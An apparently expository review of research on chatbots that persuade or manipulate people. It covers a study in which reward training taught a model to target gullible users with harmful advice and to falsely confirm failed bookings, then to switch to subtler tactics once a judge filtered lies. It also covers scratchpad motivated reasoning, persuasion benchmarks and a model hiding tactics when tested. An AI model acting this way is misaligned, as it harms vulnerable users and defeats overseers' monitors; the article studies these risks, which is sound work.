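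The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance lets us discuss a system's intentions without first examining its internals. We treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and aims whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. For example, people naturally predict a chess program's next move by asking what would help it win. Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent draws on Dennett's view. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* does too, and measures goal-directedness by how accurately we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal.

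In ordinary conversations, the description "it wants to sell insurance" predicts the behaviour of both of the shop's chatbots equally well. It fails for the habitual chatbot only when the shop changes the effect of that chatbot's words. So researchers learn most from the intentional stance when they use it to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A good fit to everyday transcripts is weak evidence that a model intends an effect.

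Summerfield and colleagues made a related criticism of research on scheming AI in 2025. They compared it to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. The GPT-4 trials are open to the same criticism, since most consist of one or two exchanges. The trials illustrate a definition but do not show how often GPT-4 behaves that way.

### What an intention would add

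Suppose the shop really had the planning chatbot and wanted to stop it from misleading customers. If the fault were a habit, deleting the misleading line or retraining the chatbot without it might be enough. A plan would be harder to remove, because the customer's false belief would still help the chatbot reach its goal.

Planned influence would also be more selective. The planning chatbot uses the sales line on a trusting customer and a misleading truth on a suspicious one, so an inspector who saw only one of those conversations would learn little about the other. Training can produce targeting without planning if a reply scores higher with one type of person than with another. Williams and colleagues, for example, found that a model could behave well with most users and steer those who seemed vulnerable. But training can only teach a model to treat people differently based on differences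 that affected its scores, whereas a planner could work out what would persuade someone unlike anyone in its training.

A planner would also respond to countermeasures. If the shop added a notice that the assistant earns commission, the planning chatbot might predict that customers would distrust it, and criticise one of the shop's other products first to seem impartial. Carroll and colleagues suggest treating adaptation that maintains or increases a system's influence as a sign of planning. Selection can also produce such adaptation, but only after new outputs have been scored. A chatbot that overcame the distrust in its first conversation with the notice in place, before any retraining, would therefore be much better evidence of a plan.

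Finally, a planner might hide its tactics. Selection can also produce concealment, since penalising obvious manipulation leaves the less obvious kind in place. But a planner could limit its concealment to times when it expected someone to look. If the planning chatbot guessed that the archive story was a test, it could keep using the sales line and appear to be acting out of habit. A researcher would then have to change what the chatbot expects without the chatbot noticing, which becomes harder as models get better at telling tests from real use.

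## Training experiments in which influence was rewarded but not requested

The phone shop and its two chatbots are imaginary, so there was no doubt about which chatbot planned. Researchers who train real systems can't settle in advance whether a system plans, but they can choose what to reward, leave out any request to mislead, and compare the system's behaviour before and after training.

The earliest experiments of this kind used very simple learners. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied programs that change the data they will later receive, as a recommender system does when its choices change what users like. They gave learners that valued only immediate reward a choice between more reward now and a better position later. Such learners should take the immediate reward. But when an outer process compared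 many learners over a longer period and copied the most successful, some came to favour the better position, although nothing in their own objective valued it. Krueger and his colleagues proposed repeatedly swapping learners between environments, so that none of them inherited the results of its own choices.

In 2022 Micah Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders on simulated users whose preferences could change. Their paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found that rewarding long-run engagement created an incentive to shift those preferences, and proposed predicting such shifts and penalising them. Training has far more possible outputs to select from in a chatbot, which writes its own replies, than in a recommender, which can only pick items from a list.

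### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. The model is a small chatbot from Meta that had already been through safety training. In most of the experiments, another copy of Llama played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The reply's reward was the average rating, Σ *r* · *P*(*r*), where *P*(*r*) is the probability that the simulated user gave the rating *r*.

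After each round of conversations, the researchers treated the highest-scoring sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. Out of 160 conversations, that makes ten of each. The researchers then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make replies like those in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. The updated model held a new round of conversations, and the cycle repeated.

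Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these conversations, covering four kinds of use divided into 28 topics such as gambling, smoking and flight booking. Llama never received the same opening twice, so it couldn't score well by memorising answers. Nobody asked it to manipulate anyone. In a talk about the study, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, the speaker describes the objective as just "get thumbs up from users".

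### What the ratings taught

In the therapy-talk setting, users bring a personal problem to the chatbot. One user, Albaro, is a chef who has stayed off heroin since an overdose. A food critic is coming that evening, and he asks whether a small dose might help him cook. The trained model told him it was a great idea. Another user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, is thinking of taking medicines from her pharmacy and selling them. The model praised the plan and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

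In the booking-assistance task, the chatbot tries to reserve a table or a flight with a software tool, which returns an error that the user can't see. The trained model told the user that the booking had gone through. In one case, it congratulated a couple on their anniversary reservation even though the hidden error message included an instruction not to provide false information after an error.

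In action-advice, users are considering a harmful act, often for the first time. In one example, a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, and the trained model suggested taking a little break. The simulated patient skipped the dose, felt wonderful, and rated the rest of the conversation highly. In political-questions, the model learned to guess the user's politics from the question and agree emphatically. It praised Stalin's use of force to a user who wondered whether violence was sometimes necessary.

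These four results differ in whether the reward depends on influencing the person. A couple who believe they have a table give a high rating because they believe it, so the reward depends on a false belief. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, the training setup contains an incentive to create that belief. In action-advice, the reward also depends on influence, through what the patient does. But Albaro arrives half persuaded, and he could rate an agreeable reply just as highly if it left his beliefs unchanged. Training there selects for agreement, and any effect on the beliefs of a real person like Albaro is a by-product, though a dangerous one. Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction when they call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and keep "tampering" for cases in which a system changes a person's preferences or values more deeply.

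Some of what the model learned carried over to new situations. After training only on action-advice, it also lied consistently about bookings. Learning a stock phrase about taking a break couldn't explain those lies, so training must have strengthened something more general, perhaps a tendency to write whatever would please the user. Williams and colleagues also found large increases in harmful behaviour in three versions of Google's Gemma-2. The largest has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with Llama's 8 billion.

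### One user in fifty

Because most people would give a thumbs-down to a chatbot that recommended heroin, Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of simulated user. "Gameable" users could be led to reward harmful replies, and the others rewarded good advice. In the therapy-talk setting, the model received notes listing each user's character traits, supposedly from earlier chats. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' worst ideas while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

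Giving harmful replies only to gameable users maximises the reward if the model can tell them apart from other users. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful reply gains three rating points from a gameable user and loses five from anyone else. If the chance that a user is gameable is *p*, the harmful reply raises the expected rating when 3*p* > 5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 62.5%. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue raises *p* above that threshold only if it is at least about 82 times as common among gameable users as among the rest.

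The notes supplied clues as strong as that. One gameable smoker, for example, "tends to follow suggestions without questioning". The researchers worried that this made the task too easy, and tried other clues:

| What distinguished gameable users | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| A plea for permission in the opening message | Harmful replies, faster than with the notes |
| Faint differences in the opening message | Little discrimination in one turn, but no trouble in two |
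| Nothing in the opening message | Harm in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with others |
| Liking red, where the others liked blue | Harmful replies, faster than with notes about gullibility |

In the third case the model had to find out during the conversation whom it was talking to, and it often got this wrong.

Half the users in these follow-up experiments were gameable. With the same illustrative ratings, a clue then has to be only 1.7 times as common among gameable users as among other users for a harmful reply to earn a higher expected rating than a harmless one. The study shows that a model can identify a tiny minority when the clues are blatant, and that it can use faint clues when gameable users are common. It doesn't show that faint clues are enough to find one user in fifty. A deployed chatbot with a memory of earlier chats might have better clues than either kind,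 because people tell chatbots a great deal about themselves.

### Two attempted repairs

The first attempted fix was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using public datasets of good and bad answers. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up 75% of the training data.

In the second method, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and vetoed harmful ones before the model could learn from them. The researchers tried four versions, including one based on written principles, one that used a five-point harm scale, and one that used vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking-assistance setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming to have made bookings. The model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit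 New York in such weather. Judges and users are both much less likely to object to this than to a false claim.

The judges' misses explain only part of the failure. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the veto caught most of the harmful conversations and the ones that got through were borderline, yet the model still learned to give plainly harmful replies. Apparently a model can learn seriously harmful behavior from many slightly harmful examples. In booking-assistance and action-advice, the judge did miss a lot, even though the researchers had told the booking judge that users couldn't see errors and that hiding one was deceptive.

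The 2024 paper described the model's switch from lying to discouragement as subtler tactics emerging "in order to fool" its judge. The conference version, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), says only that the model learned subtler behaviour. The later wording is better supported, because once the filter has removed the false bookings, selection alone can favour replies that politely divert the user.

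### Reasons written on a scratchpad

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied, on a scratchpad hidden from users. The model came from a therapy-talk run in which 10% of users were gameable. It had not been trained with written reasoning, and its first explanations were so vague that the researchers wrote an extreme prompt telling it to keep questioning its motives until it reached the root.

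The researchers then gave the model two versions of a man called Pedro, who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was afraid of losing his job. The versions differed only in his character traits. When Pedro was described as open to other ways of managing stress, the model wrote a plan in its scratchpad to warn him about relapse. When he was described as treating the chatbot's words as absolute truth, the model wrote there that the drug was the only way for him to keep his job, and gave as one reason that validating his beliefs would "keep him coming back to therapy". In its reply, it told him to take a small hit.

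The second scratchpad, which reads like a confession, is unusual. In nearly every case the model justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's own good, and sometimes it misread the user's situation to do so. When asked in general terms whether recommending drug use could ever be excusable, the same model answered that it never was. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). In people, motivated reasoning means finding arguments for a conclusion they already favour. Here, training had made the harmful reply likely, and the model's written reasons changed to fit it.

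The scratchpad may not reveal why the model replied as it did, because other research has found that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent the process that produced its answer. But there is some evidence that using the scratchpad affected the replies. When the booking model used one, it stopped inventing confirmations, though it still didn't mention the error. This doesn't show whether the particular reasons it wrote caused the change or whether any extra text would have had the same effect.

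### Where sycophancy comes from

Much of what the models learned from the ratings is an extreme form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when that makes its answers less accurate. Ordinary chatbots are sycophantic too, and they could have learned this from the text they imitate or from raters who like being agreed with. Perez and colleagues in 2022 and Sharma and colleagues in 2023 found some evidence that training on human feedback contributes. Williams and colleagues, reviewing that work, say it remains unclear how much comes from feedback and how much from the text.

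In the experiment, the same model gave mostly proper advice before the extra training and harmful agreement after it, so the ratings caused the change. The flattering phrases presumably came from the original training text, since a model has to be able to write flattery before anyone can reward it. Because the raters had been set up to reward agreement, the experiment shows that feedback can produce sycophancy, but not how much of a commercial chatbot's flattery arose that way.

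The usual tests missed the problem. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, a model answers a quiz question, then answers again after the user suggests a wrong answer. A sycophantic model switches to the user's answer. In another, the model comments on a poem or an argument that the user says they wrote. Williams and colleagues ran both on their trained models, along with a test for toxic language. The scores often hardly changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users, and with 2% gameable users they matched those of the original model. A model can evidently score normally for sycophancy and still tell a particular man to take methamphetamine. Adding safety training improved some scores, but the harmful advice continued.

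Paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, because a model generally knows nothing about the person who will rate it and can learn only tactics that work on raters in general. It can still learn to mislead them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, studied factual and coding questions and found that training on human feedback can make a model better at convincing evaluators that its wrong answers are right. The evaluators then approve more wrong answers. The study used real people, which makes it an important complement to the work with simulated users. Its subject is narrower, since an evaluator who accepts a faulty program has formed a false belief about the program but has not been encouraged to relapse. Even so, the model earns its reward because a person believes something false, as in the example of the imaginary restaurant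 table.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

Businesses and campaigns have their own reasons to train chatbots on messages that persuade people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. Each task began with a factual source: an Amazon description of an electronic product, a congressional candidate's biography or a news article. The model wrote two competing messages from it, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of these simulated people preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. They instructed the models to remain truthful.

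A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each audience member would think of the two messages. GPT-4o measured harm by comparing the messages with their sources. The table gives the results of the text-feedback runs. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests with the original model.

| Task and model | Gain in points | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
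|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation 5.7%, populism 26.7% | 7.2%, 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation 5.1%, populism 23.0% | 6.4%, 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation 1.7%, encouraging harm 1.6% | 4.8%, 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation 7.8%, encouraging harm 1.0% | 5.5%, 1.4% |

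Nine of the ten harm rates rose, but most of the rises are small in absolute terms, and the paper's abstract makes them look larger and tidier than they are. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3-point gain, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The evidence for the 14% increase is also weak. GPT-4o checked each set of sales pitches three times. It flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the original model's pitches and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the trained model's, so two of the three checks found no difference.

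The rise in false social media posts from Qwen is much firmer, because in every check the original model was below 1.8% and the trained model was above 4.6%. On the same task, false posts from Llama fell. El and Zou also repeated the experiments with an audience described only by facts such as age, education and income. The trained models won more often there too, and on average misrepresentation and populism increased, disinformation in elections didn't change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Competing for an audience can therefore make a model less honest, but whether it does, and in what way, depends on the model and the audience.

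Most of the examples are less sensational than Albaro's. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when its source didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths from a bombing when the article said at least 78. Either could have begun as a careless error of the kind language models often make. Training would reinforce such errors if specific details won contests, and the simulated audience couldn't catch them because it saw only the two messages, not the source. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers, who have their own knowledge and can look up claims, might punish fabrication.

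The researchers tested one result on people. In 925 comparisons, participants chose the trained Llama's sales pitch 520 times, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The simulated customers were therefore a good guide to which pitch people would prefer, at least for this model and task. The test did not measure whether people believed the false claims or whether those claims made the pitches attractive.

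Planning requires some idea of how listeners will react, and text feedback trains the model to predict their reactions. If planning were the main cause of the dishonesty, one might expect the text-feedback models to be clearly more dishonest than those trained only on the winning messages. Their rate of flagged messages was higher in six of ten comparisons, lower in three, and the same in one. This is weak evidence at best about the role of planning, because a model can learn to predict an audience's reaction without using that prediction when it writes.

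### Testing for manipulation that nobody requested

Training experiments are expensive, so researchers have also built benchmarks, or standard sets of test situations, to measure how manipulative existing models are. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as a choice of pension investment or a request for emotional support. GPT-4o played the user for four turns. Another copy of GPT-4o then scored the model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, including flattery, false urgency, fabrication and emotional blackmail.

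Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 out of a possible 150 points for manipulation, significantly above the other nine models. These four were among the five most capable models in a public ranking. The fifth, GPT-5.4, scored lower, which suggests that a highly capable model won't necessarily score high for manipulation.

These scores provide little evidence about unrequested manipulation, however, because the prompt comes fairly close to requesting it. It calls the model a "dialogue-guiding AI", gives it a hidden target, lists the user's vulnerabilities, and forbids it to mention the target. The judge's instructions also lean towards finding manipulation, since they count one extra sympathetic sentence as a possible case and warn against giving a zero lightly. Trained human annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations, and their standardised scores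 correlated only moderately with the judge's (0.46).

Yue and colleagues also varied the instructions. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect the user's autonomy, its average score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.4 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.0. When they pressed it harder towards a particular outcome, the two scores rose by 0.7 and 0.4. Fabrication and false claims of authority fell in both conditions, which Yue and colleagues take as a sign that the model manipulates without being prompted to. But the standard prompt they used for comparison already contained a hidden target. The experiment is better evidence about the effect of instructions, and shows that a few sentences from an operator can considerably change some models' tactics. GPT-5.4's simulated users, by contrast, resisted influence about equally well under all the prompts.

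A cleaner benchmark would give the model an ordinary request to be helpful, with no target and no list of weaknesses, and compare its replies across users who differ in how easily they are led. Williams and colleagues' tests before and after training come closer, but they work because the researchers knew which situations the training had rewarded. An outside tester without that knowledge might never try the combination of user and question that reveals the behavior.

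### Selection can produce an intention

The researchers in these studies didn't ask for manipulation, and in two of the studies the instructions discouraged it, but they set up nearly all the other conditions for it. Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that made some simulated users gameable, made the booking tool fail every time, and had users feel good after harmful acts. They concede that parts of this are unrealistic, and say they wanted to find out whether manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not how often it does. They argue that the result still matters because a small minority of real users who reward bad advice would be enough to produce manipulation. Such a minority probably exists, but a simulation can't show how large it is or how easily its members can be identified.

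The effect of copied patterns is harder to isolate than the effect of instructions. The models could already write flattery, sales talk and false confirmations, because their original training text contained all three. Comparing the models before and after training shows that reward led them to use these patterns more often and to use them with particular people. The experiments therefore best isolate the effect of selection, which acted on patterns the models had already learned by imitation.

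These experiments don't rule out planning, because selection can produce models that plan. A child who gets sweets whenever she cries may at first cry only when she is hurt, and later cry to get sweets. The reward explains how she came to have that intention. Similarly, training on ratings could strengthen a link between a model's representation of how a user will react and the reply it writes. Training would then have produced something that meets the functional definition of intention.

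Williams and colleagues' results give mixed evidence about whether their models acted with intent. The model that learned to target people who like red needed no insight into them, since a favourite colour has nothing to do with gullibility. It could have learned to associate one kind of reply with one kind of word, and the researchers compare the targeting to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. However, when they confronted a trained model about treating users differently, it sometimes refused to continue and sometimes admitted to tailoring its replies. It seemed able to give the right reasons, although nobody had trained it to explain itself. This suggests that it represented something about why the two groups received different advice, but a representation that a model can report needn't be the one that determines its replies.

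The tests in the previous section would help decide between these readings. A researcher could tell the model that Pedro, the user described as trusting, has already submitted his rating and can't change it, or that he always does the opposite of what a chatbot recommends. A model that chose its words to win his approval or steer his actions should then reply differently, while one that responds to the word "trusting" should reply as before. Williams and colleagues changed the description of the user but not the effect of the reply, so their comparison can't separate the two readings.

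Longer conversations might also allow more planning, because a system could accept a poor rating now for better ones later, as the polarising recommender did. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns, but training became unstable, and the models were not much more harmful than those trained on one or two turns. They attribute this to the weakness of their training method, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve.

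## Experiments with people

In most of the training experiments, language models played the users. Experiments with real people measure how much a chatbot's words change participants' beliefs. These experiments rarely show why the chatbot produced those words, because participants see only the text.

In most of the large experiments, researchers told the model to change people's minds, so the aim came from a person, and the results measure how well a model carries out that instruction. In a smaller group of experiments, the model had a slant or a habit of agreeing, but nobody told it to change what the participant believed. Only this smaller group bears directly on influence without intention. The experiments with a persuasive goal help to judge the size of that influence by comparison and to identify which features of a message change minds.

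### A hidden goal, with and without manipulative tactics

Google DeepMind's March 2026 study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, consists of nine experiments with 10,101 participants in all. The experiments cover public policy, finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India. Participants first recorded a view on a scale from 0 to 100. Some rated a policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. Others divided an imaginary investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one gentler.

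About a third of the participants then read information cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the question with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. Under "explicit steering", the researchers gave Gemini the covert goal of winning the participant over to one side and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", they gave it a covert goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive people or invent facts.

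Even in the "non-explicit" condition, the researchers instructed Gemini to persuade covertly. Comparing the two conditions therefore shows what an instruction to manipulate adds to an instruction to persuade covertly, but not what Gemini would do without either instruction.

The table gives the percentage of participants whose view changed in the direction that the cards or Gemini favoured, calculated from the paper's counts. People who "switched" began on the opposite side and crossed the midpoint. People who "strengthened" their view began neutral or on the favoured side and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

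| Subject and change | Cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Policy, switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Health, switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

The paper reports odds ratios. In finance, 314 people switched after talking to Gemini with only a hidden goal and 190 didn't, for odds of 1.65. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 didn't, for odds of 0.54, so the odds ratio is about 3.05. The odds ratio is 1.83 for policy and 0.79 for health, though the health difference could be due to chance. Gemini without tactics was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening people's views on health.

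Some participants also acted on their views. In finance, 60% of those who had talked to Gemini without tactics staked a bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who had read cards. In policy, 39% signed a petition, compared with 34%. Donations to a campaign group and the two health actions did not rise significantly.

The results differed between topics partly because the cards did. The health cards looked like reviews by other users and persuaded people more than the cards on other topics, so Gemini was compared with a stronger alternative. Participants also found Gemini repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

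The instruction to manipulate changed what Gemini wrote. Another language model searched Gemini's replies about policy for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two versions changed people's views on policy at about the same rate. Within conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while blaming another group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. These correlations are weak, and the researchers did not correct for testing so many. Still, they don't support the idea that more manipulative language means more successful manipulation.

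The paper's definition requires manipulation to be deliberate, but its measurements don't test for that. The judging model receives only text, so an exaggerated warning about crime counts as an appeal to fear whether Gemini chose it for its effect or repeated how people usually argue about facial recognition. The judge was right on 95% of clear examples, but it agreed with human labels on only 57% of a set built to include borderline cases. The measure of success also includes people whom Gemini convinced with good reasons.

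One part of the study did test Gemini without the goal, using generated conversations about policy with a language model playing the participant. When the researchers told Gemini only to help the simulated participant reach a decision, 1.9% of its replies contained a cue, compared with 22.3% when they gave it a covert goal and 64.5% when they also gave it tactics. Gemini therefore used manipulative language mostly when instructed to pursue a covert goal. However, the eight cues don't include flattery or agreeing too readily, so the test would miss what Llama learned from thumbs-up ratings.

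### Information as the main lever

If manipulative tactics add little, something else must be changing people's minds. To find out what, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, varied many features of the persuader. They had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 adults in the UK on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and their answers were compared with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive unmodified model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted opinions by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale.

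The researchers assigned each conversation one of eight strategies at random. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with a shift of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, a technique from doorstep campaigning, did worse than the plain instruction, as did recasting the argument in terms of moral values. Giving the model information about the participant, such as age, politics and reasons for their initial view, added less than half a point on average.

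Most of the persuasive effect in these conversations didn't depend on knowing the particular person. This matters for the question of planning because a planner's supposed advantage lies partly in tailoring its words to each person. A model that simply produced many relevant claims would have achieved much of the effect. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

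The same study includes a system much like the planning chatbot in the phone shop. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted change. Because it chose replies for their predicted effect on belief, the system as a whole meets the functional definition of intention. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points on average for open-source models, and raised a small version of Llama from about 6 points to about 9. It added only 0.6 points for commercial models.

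Choosing replies by predicted effect therefore helped, but models without this step already produced most of the effect. The comparison is limited because all the models were told to persuade, and the commercial ones may already make similar predictions internally. Hackenburg and colleagues also think the gain is probably a minimum, because the system could choose only among replies that followed the same strategy.

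Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the instruction to use facts lowered accuracy from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. Choosing replies by predicted effect also lowered the accuracy of the open-source models, by 2.2 percentage points.

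To test whether the false claims were what persuaded people, the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information. It made slightly more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Falsehood therefore looks more like a by-product of producing many claims than a tactic. The researchers wanted people to change their minds about a policy, but that didn't require anyone to believe a wrong figure about it. If some people came to believe one, as seems likely, the model influenced their beliefs in a way nobody intended, even though the conversation was meant to persuade them.

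The company that trains a model can also change its persuasiveness, perhaps without meaning to. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which is thought to be the same size, and its claims were 12.5 percentage points less accurate. For comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training would add 1.6 points. OpenAI has not published what it changed. If it was not trying to make the model better at politics, the model's persuasiveness rose as a side effect of training for something else.

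### Debaters, canvassers and a pound for charity

In 2025 the researchers predicted that a model's speed might let it beat even elite human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants typed messages to a partner for about 14 minutes without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to argue from information. The control group chatted with a model about a topic unrelated to politics.

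| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, and they could win bonuses. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their conversations. With this coaching, they shifted opinions by 9.7 points. The improvement could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

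The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it lost its lead over the coached debaters. The slower version presumably understood its listeners as well as the fast one did, so the lead probably came from volume rather than insight. Insight could still help explain why a model matched champion debaters when its replies were about as long as theirs.

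Participants were poor at judging whether what they were told was true. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants' sense of having learned a lot.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised funds for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than the control group gave, and Claude raised 21.3 pence more. The researchers had told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve.

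The participants were contacted again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

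### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

People usually use chatbots to get help, which is a different setting from political persuasion. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied such help-seeking conversations in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, using a dataset they call PUPPET. Each of their 1,035 participants in the US and the UK picked an everyday question, rated a related belief from 0 to 100, discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and then rated the belief again.

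In some conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden incentive that was either harmful or meant to benefit the user. For instance, someone who asked whether to start investing might talk to a version that served a commercial interest. The relevant belief was that investing more money, even at high risk, is generally beneficial. Other incentives were to make users dependent on the chatbot or to weaken their concern for privacy.

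For their main result, Shen and colleagues compared how much people's beliefs changed with nine scores from four existing methods for spotting manipulation or deception in text. Eight of the nine correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, for a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, was 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in belief change. Language models did better when asked directly to predict a participant's second rating from the conversation and the first rating. The correlations between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, but the typical error was still around 20 points.

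The detectors' failure may look worse than it is. The researchers measured the size of each change but not its direction, so a participant who moved 15 points away from the view GPT-4o was promoting counted the same as one who moved 15 points towards it. People's answers also drift when they use the same slider twice. Ratings changed by about 16 points on average, but the median change, with direction taken into account, was close to zero. Some of the movement was therefore probably noise, which no detector could predict.

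Even so, the result agrees with Google DeepMind's finding that the frequency of cues poorly predicted success. Shen and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Sahand Sabour and colleagues, in which a hidden incentive alone shifted people towards harmful choices nearly as well as one combined with explicit psychological strategies. A monitor that searches replies for manipulative phrases could therefore miss conversations that changed someone's mind and flag ones that had no effect.

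### Suggestions from an opinionated writing assistant

A writing assistant can influence people without addressing them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a language-model assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the finished posts. The assistant's slant affected both the opinions expressed in the posts and the writers' answers to a survey about social media afterwards.

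The researchers instructed the assistant to slant its suggestions, but its task was to help complete a post, not to change the writer's mind. Any persuasive aim in the suggested sentences was directed at the post's readers. The change in the writer's own attitude was a side effect of this task, though the researchers were looking for it.

One explanation, described in *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people who write with AI stop retrieving ideas from memory and start evaluating and elaborating on what the assistant suggests. Someone who would have remembered a friendship that began online may never look for that memory if the assistant has already suggested a sentence about teenagers and anxiety. The paper argues that this happens in the same way whether the assistant's bias is explicit or implicit. If so, a bias that a model absorbed from its training text could affect writers as much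 as one that someone added deliberately.

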